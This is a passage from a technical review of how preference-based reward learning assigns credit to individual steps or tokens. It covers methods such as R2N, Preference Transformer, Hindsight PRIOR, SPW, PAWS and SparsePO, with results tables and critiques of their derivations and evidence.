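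A method that doesn't learn the reward itself can lose the benefit of a sparse reward, even with fixed features. In the four-step corridor, only the goal step has a reward, which is 4, but every position before the goal has a value of 4. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They look at direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, so the language model has to learn values for partial replies. In a task they constructed with two-token replies, an L1-penalised reward model could use the sparsity, but no estimator for direct preference optimisation could improve on an error of order d/n.

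They also trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of replies, and a separate reward model did better as the data shrank. This is consistent with their theory, but they used no sparsity penalty, so the result doesn't show that sparsity was the cause.

### Sparse features in robot tasks

With one indicator feature per state, a sparse θ means both that few features matter and that few states matter. In other representations, these are separate assumptions. For example, Halfcheetah's reward is mostly forward speed, a single feature that matters in every state. In a maze with one rewarded square, only one state matters, but recognising it takes all the position coordinates.

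Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) tested the first kind of sparsity in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*. They added random numbers to the states of five simulated control tasks until 70% or 90% of the inputs were noise. In Cheetah-run, for example, the state grew from 17 numbers to 171. A simulated judge compared segments using the true reward.

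The method, R2N, starts by removing a random 80% of the connections from the inputs to the first layer of the reward network. After every 100 updates, it drops the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number where the loss would change fastest. It prunes the agent's networks in a similar way. The reward network gradually connects more to useful inputs than to noise, without a penalty term.

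The table compares final returns for PEBBLE, an existing preference-based algorithm, with and without these changes. The L1 version penalises the reward network's weights. Its figures are averages over 5 runs, and the others are over 14.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with L1 | PEBBLE with R2N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 400 | 660 | 690 | 717 |
| Walker-walk | 4,000 | 341 | 340 | 455 |
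| Cheetah-run | 1,000 | 238 | 240 | 405 |
| Quadruped-walk | 4,000 | 185 | 218 | 309 |
| Humanoid-stand | 10,000 | 6 | 8 | 128 |

R2N also changes the agent's networks, so the comparison that makes L1 look almost useless is unfair to it. In a separate experiment on Cheetah-run, Muslimani and colleagues applied R2N to one part at a time. The average return was 265 with a sparse reward network alone, 327 with sparse agent networks alone and 385 with both. The 265 is close to the 240 for L1, given standard errors of 23 and 15. Sparsity in the reward network clearly helped only when sparse networks also let the agent ignore the noise.

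R2N's advantage over plain PEBBLE depends on the amount and type of noise. With no added noise, R2N scored 710 on Cheetah-run and PEBBLE scored 765. When the noise imitated the distributions of the real inputs, R2N still did better on Cheetah-run, scoring 220 to PEBBLE's 94, but the two methods performed about equally on Walker-walk.

On Cheetah-run with 90% noise, R2N scored 373 with 100 comparisons, while plain PEBBLE scored only 277 with 10,000. These scores probably exaggerate how many comparisons R2N saves, because a shortage of comparisons does not seem to be what held plain PEBBLE back. R2N itself improved only to 416 with 10,000 comparisons. PEBBLE's agent also had to learn to move with 154 irrelevant inputs, which more comparisons would not remove.

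## Importance weights from attention, world models and demonstrations

Zhang and Kashima learn state weights and rewards from the same comparisons, and use an L1 penalty to make most of the weights small. Several other methods weight the steps of a segment without penalising the weights. Some use attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of a sequence contributes to a transformer network's output. Others use an expert's demonstration, or the reasons people give for their choices.

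### Attention over the segment

Preference Transformer, the method of Kim and colleagues, processes a segment in two stages. A transformer first turns each step t into a vector that summarises the segment up to that step. An attention layer then computes a query, a key and a single number rₜ from each vector, where rₜ is the reward. For each step, the layer compares that step's query with every key and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the resulting scores and divides them by their total. This gives a set of positive weights that sum to one. Averaging these sets over all the queries gives one weight wₜ per step, and the return is

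R(A) = Σ wₜrₜ.

This return goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss with no extra term. As in Zhang and Kashima's method, the weights are learned only from the judge's answers.

The agent trains on rₜ alone, whereas Zhang and Kashima's agent trains on the product of weight and reward. The reward it maximises can therefore differ from the weighted reward that the model fitted to the judge's answers. Suppose two steps have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and rewards of 1 and 5. The first step contributes more to the weighted return (0.9 against 0.5), but the agent gets five times as much reward for the second.

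Kim and colleagues labelled 100 to 1,000 pairs per task themselves. The table gives average scores for agents trained on four kinds of reward. For the first two groups, a score of 100 is roughly expert level, and for the robot arms the score is the percentage of successful attempts.

| Tasks | True reward | Equal weights, no memory | Equal weights, with memory | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
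| Four-legged robot in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arms | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The first two groups come from D4RL, where agents can sometimes do well with wrong rewards, but the large gaps in the maze suggest that the learned rewards mattered there. The weights' contribution is less clear. The version with memory uses a different kind of network, so its lower scores could have other causes. In another experiment, the Hopper robot learned a double backflip from 300 comparisons with Preference Transformer, but failed to learn it with a reward that had no memory. That task requires counting rotations, so the result supports memory more than weighting.

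### Weights that sum to one

When non-negative weights sum to one, their L1 norm is always one, so an L1 penalty has no effect. A ridge penalty works against sparsity because it favours equal weights. For four steps, equal weights of 0.25 have a sum of squares of 0.25, while putting all the weight on one step gives 1.

Sparsity has to come from the rule that turns scores into weights, or from a different penalty. Dividing the scores by a temperature τ before the softmax controls how concentrated the weights are.

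| Rule | Weights | Sum of absolute values | Sum of squares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, τ infinite | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| Softmax, τ = 2 | 0.35, 0.28, 0.21, 0.16 | 1 | 0.27 | 1.35 |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 0.44, 0.30, 0.16, 0.10 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.25 |
| Softmax, τ = 0.5 | 0.61, 0.27, 0.08, 0.03 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Sparsemax | 0.7, 0.3, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| All weight on one step | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

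A lower temperature concentrates the weights but never makes one exactly zero. Entropy, −Σ wₜ log wₜ, measures how spread out the weights are, so adding it to the loss as a penalty favours concentrated weights. Sparsemax produces exact zeros by shifting all the scores by the same amount and setting any negative results to zero, with the shift chosen so that the rest sum to one. Here it adds 0.7 to every score.

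Preference Transformer uses an ordinary softmax, and averaging over queries can spread the weights further. Even if each query put all its weight on one step, the average would be spread over multiple steps if that step differed between queries.

Training can get around Zhang and Kashima's penalties by shrinking all the weights together while the rewards grow. A fixed sum prevents this, but it also makes importance relative to the segment. In a 60-step segment where nothing happens, the weights still average 1/60 and one is still the largest, whereas Zhang and Kashima's weights could all be close to zero.

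Because the weights sum to 1, comparisons also can't reveal a constant c added to every reward. The return becomes Σ wₜ(rₜ + c) = R(A) + c, whatever the segment's length, so c cancels when the model compares two segments. With ordinary summed rewards, comparing segments of different lengths would reveal it. The return is a weighted average, so a segment of two steps, each with a reward of 1, is worth as much as a segment of ten such steps. This builds duration neglect into the model, which may suit a person's memory of an episode but not a task in which staying upright for longer is better.

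### Attention from a world model

Verma and Metcalf's Hindsight PRIOR takes its weights from a transformer that learns to predict the next state from the preceding steps. When this world model predicts how a segment ends, its attention layers assign a weight to each earlier step. A step's importance, αₜ, is its average weight over the layers. The idea is that the steps that best predict what follows also summarise the behaviour, and people attend to these steps when they judge it.

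The algorithm uses these weights to set a target for each step's reward, rather than multiplying the rewards by them. It adds up the predicted rewards to get the segment's return G, and gives each step a target of αₜG. It then adds the mean squared difference between rewards and targets, multiplied by a strength λ, to the cross-entropy loss. Suppose four steps each have a reward of 1, and their importances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1. The return is 4, so the targets are 0.4, 0.4, 2.8 and 0.4, and the extra loss is 1.08λ. Training makes the rewards themselves uneven, and the agent uses these rewards directly.

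The importances are positive, so every target has the same sign as the return. If a segment contains one good moment and one bad one, rewards that match their targets will have the same sign for both.

The method builds on PEBBLE. With simulated judges, it raised the average success rate on the Meta-World robot-arm tasks from 0.56 to 0.66. On the locomotion tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, the average normalised return rose from 0.48 to 0.59. On a window-opening task, the method did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE did with perfect labels.

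To test whether the attention weights mattered, Verma and Metcalf also gave every step an equal share of the return. This version did about as well as PEBBLE, sometimes better, but worse than the version with attention. The world model's weights therefore seem to contain useful information. However, making them less uniform brought no further gain, so there is no sign that greater sparsity would have helped.

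When λ was very large, the agent learned nothing. The extra loss doesn't depend on which segment the judge preferred, and a reward of zero everywhere minimizes it.

Verma and Metcalf acknowledge that different people may find different states important. The world model learns from behaviour alone, so it would assign identical importances for two judges with opposite tastes who compared the same segments.

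### Similarity to an expert's steps

Gao and colleagues first show that, on Meta-World tasks, standard reward learning with a plain Bradley-Terry model produced almost flat rewards within each segment, although the true rewards varied a lot. In a task where a robot arm unplugs a peg, more than 40% of steps had a true reward below 0.05, but most of the learned rewards were around 0.4 to 0.5.

They argue that the loss only requires the preferred segment to have a slightly higher total, and stops pushing the segments apart once it does. In fact the push shrinks gradually. Its size is 1 − P, where P is the predicted probability that the preferred segment wins, and it is still 0.27 when that segment leads by 1. But small differences per step can add up to a confident prediction, since an average lead of 0.06 per step over 50 steps gives a total lead of 3 and a probability of 0.95. The loss also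 favours flat rewards because it pushes equally on every step.

Their solution, Search-Based Preference Weighting (SPW), uses a demonstration by an expert. For each step in a segment, the algorithm finds the most similar state-action pair in the demonstration and measures the distance dₜ to it. The weight is

wₜ = exp(−dₜ/τ) / Σ exp(−dₖ/τ),

where the sum covers all the steps in the segment. If four steps are at distances of 0, 0.4, 1 and 1.5, their weights are those in the softmax rows of the table above. The return Σ wₜrₜ then goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the loss has no extra term. For a given comparison, the loss changes each step's reward at a rate proportional to its weight, so steps that resemble the expert's receive most of the credit or blame.

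The weights depend only on the demonstration and the segment, so training can't shrink them to avoid a penalty. They also can't collapse before the rewards have been learned.

On the peg task, the distribution of SPW's learned rewards was much closer to the true distribution than the plain model's was. Gao and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. The divergence was 4.46 for the plain model and 0.48 for SPW. However, the measure depends only on how often each reward value occurs, so a model that gave the right set of rewards to the wrong steps would also have a divergence of zero. Gao and colleagues also plot the rewards within segments of two other tasks, which is better evidence of credit assignment. In those plots, SPW followed the true rewards closely while the plain model stayed nearly flat.

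#### Success rates with 100 and 200 labels

Gao and colleagues then trained agents on eight Meta-World tasks, using a single demonstration by an agent trained on the true reward. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs. LiRE, which learns from ranked lists of segments, performed best among the baselines that used no demonstration.

| Task | Plain, 100 labels | LiRE, 100 | SPW, 100 | Plain, 200 labels | LiRE, 200 | SPW, 200 |
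|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg-unplug-side | 32.8 | 34.8 | 45.2 | 28.4 | 39.6 | 63.2 |
| Box-close | 1.6 | 16.8 | 46.8 | 2.0 | 25.6 | 41.2 |
| Sweep | 40.4 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 74.8 |
| Sweep-into | 32.4 | 54.8 | 57.6 | 24.8 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| Handle-pull-side | 30.0 | 61.2 | 53.2 | 27.4 | 65.4 | 59.0 |
| Dial-turn | 34.0 | 44.8 | 46.4 | 44.0 | 50.4 | 48.4 |
| Drawer-open | 92.4 | 80.0 | 99.2 | 94.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
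| Lever-pull | 98.0 | 94.8 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 93.2 | 98.4 |
| Average | 45.2 | 54.2 | 62.1 | 42.5 | 56.1 | 68.7 |

The standard deviation across runs was often above 10 points, so several of the smaller leads could be due to chance. The overall advantage is less likely to be, especially on box-close. Preference Transformer averaged 34% with 100 labels and 39% with 200, about 11 and 4 points below the plain model, perhaps because a transformer has too many parameters to fit with so few labels.

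Unlike these methods, SPW used the demonstration, so it is fairer to compare it with others that did too. The best of those was D-REX, which adds artificial comparisons between the demonstration and ordinary segments. It averaged 47% with 100 labels and 45% with 200. Methods that used the demonstration without any preferences usually failed, though rewards based only on similarity to the expert reached 54% on the sweep task, slightly more than SPW did with 100 labels.

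With 200 labels, Gao and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5, 0.7, 1, 2 and infinity. Performance was best at 0.7 and fell as higher temperatures made the weights more equal. An infinite temperature, which gives every step the same weight, was clearly worse than the others. These results support concentrating the weights somewhat, but 0.5, which concentrates them most, did worse than 0.7.

#### Weighting against redistribution

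Gao and colleagues also used their expert-based weights in a loss like Hindsight PRIOR's, where each step's target is its weight times the segment's return.

| Task | Redistribution, 100 labels | SPW, 100 | Redistribution, 200 | SPW, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 39.2 | 50.0 | 36.8 | 74.8 |
| Handle-pull-side | 31.2 | 50.4 | 32.8 | 59.0 |
| Dial-turn | 34.4 | 46.4 | 38.4 | 48.4 |

(For handle-pull-side with 100 labels, the paper gives SPW's success rate as 50.4 here and 53.2 in its main results.)

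With 100 labels, redistribution was hardly better than the plain model. Gao and colleagues suggest that the squared-error term conflicts with the preference loss. This could happen in a bad segment. If the segment's return is −4, a step with a weight of 0.7 gets a target of −2.8, so the step most like the expert's gets the lowest reward. SPW avoids this because a large weight doesn't determine whether the reward should be high or low. The comparison doesn't test Hindsight PRIOR itself, whose weights come from a world model.

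#### Human labels and the need for a demonstration

In a further test, experienced annotators labelled 200 pairs for each of two tasks. Agents trained with SPW succeeded 56% of the time on box-close and 70% on sweep-into, compared with 19% and 39% for Preference Transformer, and 2% and 40% for D-REX. Gao and colleagues think SPW did well because a few key states drive people's preferences and SPW can identify them. But the weights do not depend on the annotators' answers, so while the result shows that they help to learn a useful reward from human labels, it does not show that they match the annotators' reasons.

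Weighting states by their similarity to an expert's could even downweight the state that decided a comparison. If a robot drops an object that the expert never dropped, that moment may be far from every step in the demonstration and get a very small weight. The preference loss would then lower the predicted reward for the segment's more expert-like steps instead.

SPW also requires a demonstration, which people can't easily give for a body very unlike their own, such as a one-legged robot's.

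### Reasons that people give in words

Researchers can also ask judges what mattered to them. Holk, Marta and Leite (2024) did this in *PREDILECT*, using a simulation where a robot has to reach a star while moving among three people. Participants compared two clips and could then type a reason for their choice. GPT-4 turned the reason into one or more features from a fixed list (distance to the goal, distance to people, and speed). For each feature, it also recorded whether the robot had behaved well and whether the feature's value was high or low.

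For example, if a participant wrote that the robot kept well away from people, the program would search the preferred clip for a short stretch where the robot was farthest from them and mark it as a positive highlight. Two extra loss terms are meant to raise the rewards in positive highlights and lower them in negative ones.

Forty participants, half of them with the text box, each compared 20 pairs. An agent trained on the 400 preferences with reasons reached a reward of just over 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for one trained on 400 preferences without reasons. When participants had a preference, they gave a reason 61% of the time. Judged against a human reading of the same text, GPT-4 correctly identified the features in 86% of cases, whether the behaviour was good or bad in 77%, and whether the values were high or low in 80%. About 12% of the time, it reported a feature that the participant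 hadn't mentioned.

Holk and colleagues also used a simulated judge on two standard control tasks, where the method learned faster with 200 comparisons than the baseline did with 400. In the Cheetah task, however, the highlights were based on forward speed, which is most of what the true reward measures. Because the highlights revealed so much of the reward, this result is weaker evidence of what ordinary explanations can add.

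PREDILECT is the only one of these methods in which the judge states directly what mattered. Its main restriction is the list of features, which somebody has to write in advance with a formula for measuring each one. A reason that isn't on the list has no effect on the highlights.

### Masks learned from returns

Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, do use an L1 penalty, but they learn from the returns of whole episodes instead of from preferences. Their method, Deep State Identifier, has two networks. One predicts an episode's return from its video. The other gives each frame a mask value mₜ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the frame. The loss for the second network is

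λₛ · E(m) + λᵣ · Σ |mₜ| − λᵥ · E(1 − m),

where E(m) is the error in the predicted return when the video is masked by m. The first term keeps the frames needed to predict the return. The second is the sparsity penalty, and it works because the mask values don't have to sum to one. The third, called the reverse loss, rewards the detector if the discarded frames are useless for predicting the return.

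Liu and colleagues tested these terms in a grid world where an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a ball. They labelled the critical states themselves, such as those just before the agent opens a door or picks up the key. The F1 score below is high only if the detector finds most of these states and marks few others.

| Terms in the loss | F1 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | 69.0 |
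| Prediction and L1 | Unstable |
| L1 and reverse | 74.4 |
| Prediction and reverse | 76.1 |
| All three | 80.3 |

The detector marked every state as critical when trained with prediction alone, and none when only the L1 penalty was added. Zhang and Kashima prevented a similar collapse with a warm-up, but here the reverse loss prevents it. Once that loss was in place, the L1 penalty raised the score by about four points. This is some evidence that a sparsity penalty can help find critical states, although it comes from one simple environment with hand-made labels.

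The masks are also harder to rescale than Zhang and Kashima's weights. Mask values can't exceed 1, and the return predictor trains only on complete videos, so it can't learn to compensate for frames the mask has dimmed. However, the method needs a return, or at least a record of success or failure, for every episode, whereas a preference only shows which of two segments was better.

### Whether attention explains a judgement

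Preference Transformer and Hindsight PRIOR both treat attention weights as measures of importance. Researchers in natural language processing have long disputed whether attention explains a network's output. The main objection, that very different attention weights can produce the same output, also applies to preference learning.

Suppose four steps have rewards of 2, 2, 0 and 0. The weights (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) both give a return of 1, but they mark different steps as important. If all the rewards in a segment are equal, the weights have no effect on the return. Gao and colleagues make a similar criticism of Preference Transformer. They find its attention weights difficult to interpret because the model learns only from labels on whole segments.

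A step's weight may also reflect earlier events rather than what happened at that step. In Preference Transformer, the vector for step 40 summarises all the earlier steps, so a fall at step 20 could cause a large weight at step 40. Liu and colleagues raise a related problem with attention in reinforcement learning more generally. Attention usually acts on internal features that don't line up with the input, which makes it hard to identify critical moments from high attention values.

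Preference Transformer's weights are part of its formula for the return, so with the rewards fixed, one can calculate exactly how moving weight from one step to another would change the predicted preference. The weights correctly describe the last stage of the model's calculation, but they don't explain why a reward is high or show what a person noticed.

Kim and colleagues offer some evidence that the weights rise at meaningful events. In one successful maze segment, the weight rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal, and in a failed one it rose when the robot flipped over. The rewards followed a different pattern, so the weights weren't simply a copy of them. But two segments are too few to show how often such peaks coincide with events that matter to people.

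Attention can also be useful without being an explanation. Hindsight PRIOR lost most of its advantage when equal weights replaced the attention weights, so the attention weights helped it learn the reward even though they contained no information about the judge.

Researchers could test Preference Transformer directly by replacing a trained model's importance weights with equal weights or another segment's weights and counting how many predicted choices change. If few changed, the weights would explain little about the predictions. To test whether the weights explain people's choices, they would also need judges to mark the moments that decided each comparison.

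### Learning from whole segments instead

By contrast, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid training the agent on step-level values. They point out that training fits the model to segment totals, but the agent then uses the model's values for single steps, which those totals only partly determine.

PAWS first learns an advantage for each state-action pair by putting the summed advantages of two segments into the Bradley-Terry formula. This follows the regret model of preference. The agent then learns by copying recorded actions, with every action in a segment weighted by

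exp(A/λ),

where A is the segment's total advantage and λ controls how selective the copying is. With λ = 1, the actions in a segment with an advantage of 2 count 7.4 times as much as those in a segment with an advantage of 0. The algorithm sets λ by choosing an effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where each w is one segment's weight. Ten equal weights give an effective size of 10, and one dominant weight gives a size close to 1.

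The table gives average success rates in percent on ten Meta-World tasks. In the step-level versions, the agent trains on advantages of single steps instead of whole segments.

| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 46.2 | 57.3 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| Step-level, simple network | 40 | 67 |
| Step-level, transformer | 44 | 63 |
| PAWS, simple network | 50.8 | 78.3 |
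| PAWS, transformer | 51.6 | 78.2 |

The comparison with the step-level versions is the most informative because it changes how the agent uses the advantages while keeping the network type the same. With 500 preference comparisons, using whole segments raised success by 11 points for the simple network and 15 for the transformer. The lead over Preference Transformer was about 5 points with 500 preference comparisons, but only 1 or 2 with 50.

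In another experiment, Taranovic and colleagues trained the advantage function on 64-step segments and then used shorter segments to train the agent. Success fell from 78.2% with 64 steps to 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. They also ranked segments by how likely the trained agents were to take the recorded actions, and compared this with the same ranking for an expert. The average rank correlation was low for both kinds of training, at 0.22 for segment-level and 0.05 for step-level.

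Ten people then compared 50 pairs for each of two tasks. On a door-opening task, the two versions of PAWS succeeded 82% and 86% of the time, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer. On a button-pressing task, they succeeded 57% and 56% of the time, compared with 55% for Preference Transformer, a difference well within the margin of error.

These results seriously challenge methods that learn step values from comparisons alone, including Preference Transformer and Zhang and Kashima's method. They are less of a challenge to SPW and PREDILECT, which add information about individual steps from another source. Taranovic and colleagues did not compare PAWS with either.

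The data also suited whole-segment weights. For each task, the segments came from four agents of different skill, so a segment by a poor agent was likely to be poor throughout. Taranovic and colleagues consider this more realistic than adding random errors to an expert's actions, but think single-step weights would probably do better with random errors. The simulated judge based its preferences on an expert agent's action probabilities, which approximate advantages, so it matched the preference model that PAWS assumes.

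PAWS gives every action in a segment the same weight, even when one moment decides the comparison. This is the opposite problem from putting too much weight on a single step. Suppose a BeamRider player flies well for 59 steps and then makes a fatal mistake. If the mistake gives the segment a low total advantage, all 60 actions get the same small weight, and the agent learns little from the 59 good ones. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for segments that mix good and bad actions, and suggest adding learned weights for individual steps, perhaps from attention within the segment.

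## Token weights in language model preference training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and a complete response is a trajectory. A judge who compares two responses to the same prompt therefore compares two trajectories from the same starting state. Working out which tokens account for the judge's choice is again a credit assignment problem.

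Two text responses pass through the same states until they first differ, but unlike trajectories in a game or a robot simulation, they cannot reach a shared state again. Even an identical word after that point follows different text, so it belongs to a different state.

### The log-ratio in direct preference optimisation

Most token-weighting methods modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO keeps a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, called the reference model. The aim is a high reward without moving far from the reference:

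maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π is the model in training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' responses. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. For any given reward, the best model is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

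r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Both responses share the prompt, so Z(x) cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. DPO can therefore use the log-ratio as the reward and train the language model directly on the comparisons.

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

aₜ = log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎).

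The loss is −log σ(β[Σ aₜ over the chosen response − Σ aₜ over the rejected one]), where σ is the logistic function. So βaₜ acts as the reward for step t, and every step has a weight of 1.

Suppose the chosen response is "The film was good" and the rejected one is "The film was weak". Training has doubled the probability of "good" from 0.1 to 0.2 and halved that of "weak" from 0.1 to 0.05. Their log-ratios are 0.69 and −0.69. The first three words have the same log-ratios in both responses, so they cancel. With β = 1, the difference between the responses is 1.39 and the predicted probability of the judge's choice is 0.80.

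### Words that both responses share

*TAB-PO* (2026), a method for structured outputs such as JSON, uses this cancellation to explain a weakness of DPO. The tokens before the first difference get no training signal, even if the model has low confidence in them. After the first difference, brackets and quotation marks no longer cancel, so part of each DPO update can go to tokens unrelated to whether the answer is right.

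Shared words can also do harm. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, calculate what one small training step does to each response. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. Up to a common positive factor, the changes are

chosen: ‖g_c‖² − g_c·g_r,  rejected: g_c·g_r − ‖g_r‖².

If ‖g_c‖² is 4, ‖g_r‖² is 9 and g_c·g_r is 5, the chosen response's log-probability changes by −1 and the rejected one's by −4. The gap widens by 3, which lowers the loss, but the model becomes less likely to write the response the judge preferred.

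Words that appear in both the chosen and rejected responses make g_c·g_r large. Yuan and colleagues demonstrated this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were only "Positive" and "Negative", the correct one became more likely. When both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement", the correct response became less likely, and its probability fell more than with a shorter shared ending. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions, while those for some of the shared words were almost identical. Only one token distinguishes the responses in this task, and the shared tokens interfere with training. Yuan and colleagues suggest learning a mask over tokens with a sparsity penalty.

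### SparsePO's learned masks

Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, learn such a mask while training the language model. They start from the idea that a preference often depends on a few words, such as a toxic term. Their score for a response is

β Σ m_u(t) · aₜ − β Σ m_d(t) · Dₜ,

where Dₜ is the divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token. The reward mask m_u multiplies each token's log-ratio, much as Zhang and Kashima's w(s) multiplies a state's contribution. The divergence mask m_d sets how much each token counts in keeping the model near the reference. The two masks can be the same or separate. The difference between the two responses' scores goes into the logistic function as usual.

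A small network computes the mask from the reference model's hidden states, the vectors each layer produces for each token. For every layer, it takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It then combines the layers' results in another weighted sum and applies a second ReLU, so the mask is exactly 0 whenever that sum is negative. Christopoulou and colleagues first tried separate networks for chosen and rejected responses, but these overfitted.

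The ReLU can output exact zeros but doesn't encourage them, because it doesn't penalise positive outputs. The loss in the 2024 version has no L1 term, but the settings for the dialogue experiments list an L1 strength of 0.001 on both masks, so at least some of the reported models were trained with a sparsity penalty.

A second variant, MaPO, computes token weights from the reference model's activations instead of learning a mask. It averages the activations for each token, then standardises these averages across the response. Standardised values have a mean of zero, so some tokens should get negative weights unless the code clips them, which Christopoulou and colleagues do not describe.

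### Zeros that the derivation rules out

Christopoulou and colleagues derive their loss by letting a mask m multiply the divergence term in a token-level version of DPO's objective. The best policy is then proportional to

π_ref · exp(Q/(βm)),

where Q is the expected return after choosing a particular token. Take two tokens that the reference model considers equally likely, with Q values of 1 and 0, and let β = 1. The better token gets a probability of 0.73 if m = 1, 0.88 if m = 0.5, and more than 0.9999 if m = 0.1. At m = 0 the formula divides by zero. The derivation therefore assumes that every mask value exceeds a small positive constant, but the ReLU produces zeros, which are the purpose of the method.

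This also reverses the effect of a small mask value. In the derivation, a small m lets the model move far from the reference at that token. In training, m multiplies the log-ratio, so a small m weakens the token's direct training signal, and a zero removes it. The token's probability can then change only because training on other tokens updates the parameters they share.

Another assumption is that no mask value exceeds 1, but a ReLU's output has no upper limit. Once the model ranks a pair correctly, doubling every mask value doubles the gap between the scores and lowers the loss without changing the language model. Weight decay on the mask network restrains this. But the mask is dropped after training, so any fit gained from larger mask values is lost when the model is used.

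The divergence term also appears to be wrong. The derivation subtracts the average of the log-ratio under the reference model, which is never positive, but then replaces it with a divergence averaged under the trained model, which is never negative. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 each under the reference model, and 0.8 and 0.2 under the trained model, the first token's advantage should be 0.69 when βm = 1, but the published formula gives 0.28. The loss can still work well in practice, but it doesn't follow from the theory of preference it is based on.

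### Film reviews, dialogue and code

Christopoulou and colleagues define sparsity as the share of mask values equal to zero. They first measured it while training GPT2-Large to write positive film reviews, a task where few words should matter, with a sentiment classifier as the judge. The reward mask's sparsity started at about 80% and fell during training, to as low as 20% for some values of β. They suggest that the mask first includes the most informative words and then gradually adds others.

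A mask that is 80% zeros at the start of training can't yet reflect much learning from preferences. Those zeros may come mostly from the network's random initial parameters. In the runs that ended with 20% zeros, four-fifths of the tokens still had nonzero weight, even in a task this simple. The best evidence that the masks pick out sentiment words is a single heatmap, in which separate masks gave weight to phrases such as "watch it again" and little to the rest of the sentence.

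For dialogue, the SparsePO paper trained Pythia 1.4B on human comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, then tested it on reasoning and instruction-following benchmarks. The supervised model that both SparsePO and DPO started from averaged 7.22. SparsePO with a shared mask lowered the average to 6.65, and DPO lowered it to 5.74. The benchmarks don't measure helpfulness or harmlessness. SparsePO also used half the learning rate of the other methods, which by itself would keep the model closer to its starting point.

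In a test on the smaller Pythia 410M, replacing the learned mask with random numbers between 0 and 1 lowered the average from 8.14 to 7.51. This is weak evidence that the learned mask matters, because 8.14 was the best of five results with different amounts of weight decay on the mask. The other four ranged from 7.46 to 7.89, so the random mask beat one of them and came close to two others. A version with only zeros and ones scored 7.01.

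For code, Christopoulou and colleagues trained StarCoder-1B on pairs of programs, one that passed its tests and one that failed. The table gives percentages of problems solved. Pass@1 is the chance that a single program works, and pass@100 is the share of problems for which at least one of 100 programs works. MBPP supplied the training problems, and HumanEval is a separate benchmark.

| Method | HumanEval, pass@1 | HumanEval, pass@100 | MBPP, pass@1 | MBPP, pass@100 |
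|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 12.22 | 38.41 | 17.83 | 59.60 |
| DPO | 14.61 | 46.34 | 21.36 | 62.40 |
| SparsePO, shared mask | 14.15 | 42.68 | 20.92 | 64.80 |
| SparsePO, separate masks | 14.39 | 44.51 | 19.81 | 62.00 |

At pass@100, SparsePO with a shared mask solved 12 more of MBPP's 500 test problems than DPO, but 6 fewer of HumanEval's 164. DPO scored slightly higher at pass@1 on both benchmarks. These differences are small enough that another training run might reverse them.

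In a later version of *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2025) report win rate gains of 10 points for summarisation and 3 for dialogue. Its abstract no longer lists code among the tasks.

### When few tokens matter

The reward masks were much less sparse for code than for film reviews. Christopoulou and colleagues found that a sparsity of 60% to 80% worked best for helpfulness, and 20% to 40% for code and summaries. They reason that one toxic word can ruin a reply, while a program has to be correct throughout.

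The mask's low sparsity on code could mean either that many tokens matter or that few do and the mask network can't identify them. A program often fails because of a single mistake, such as a wrong comparison sign, so very few tokens may decide which program is preferred in any one pair. But the mistake is in a different place each time, and the network would have to detect it from the reference model's hidden states alone. If it can't, the best it can do is give some weight to every token that might be wrong, which includes most of the program.

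Sentiment is easier because the same words matter across reviews. A learned mask should be most useful when the decisive tokens are few and recognisable without knowing which response won. Pairs that differ in only one place, like those of Yuan and colleagues, would make a good test because researchers would know in advance which tokens the mask should select.

### Other sources of weights

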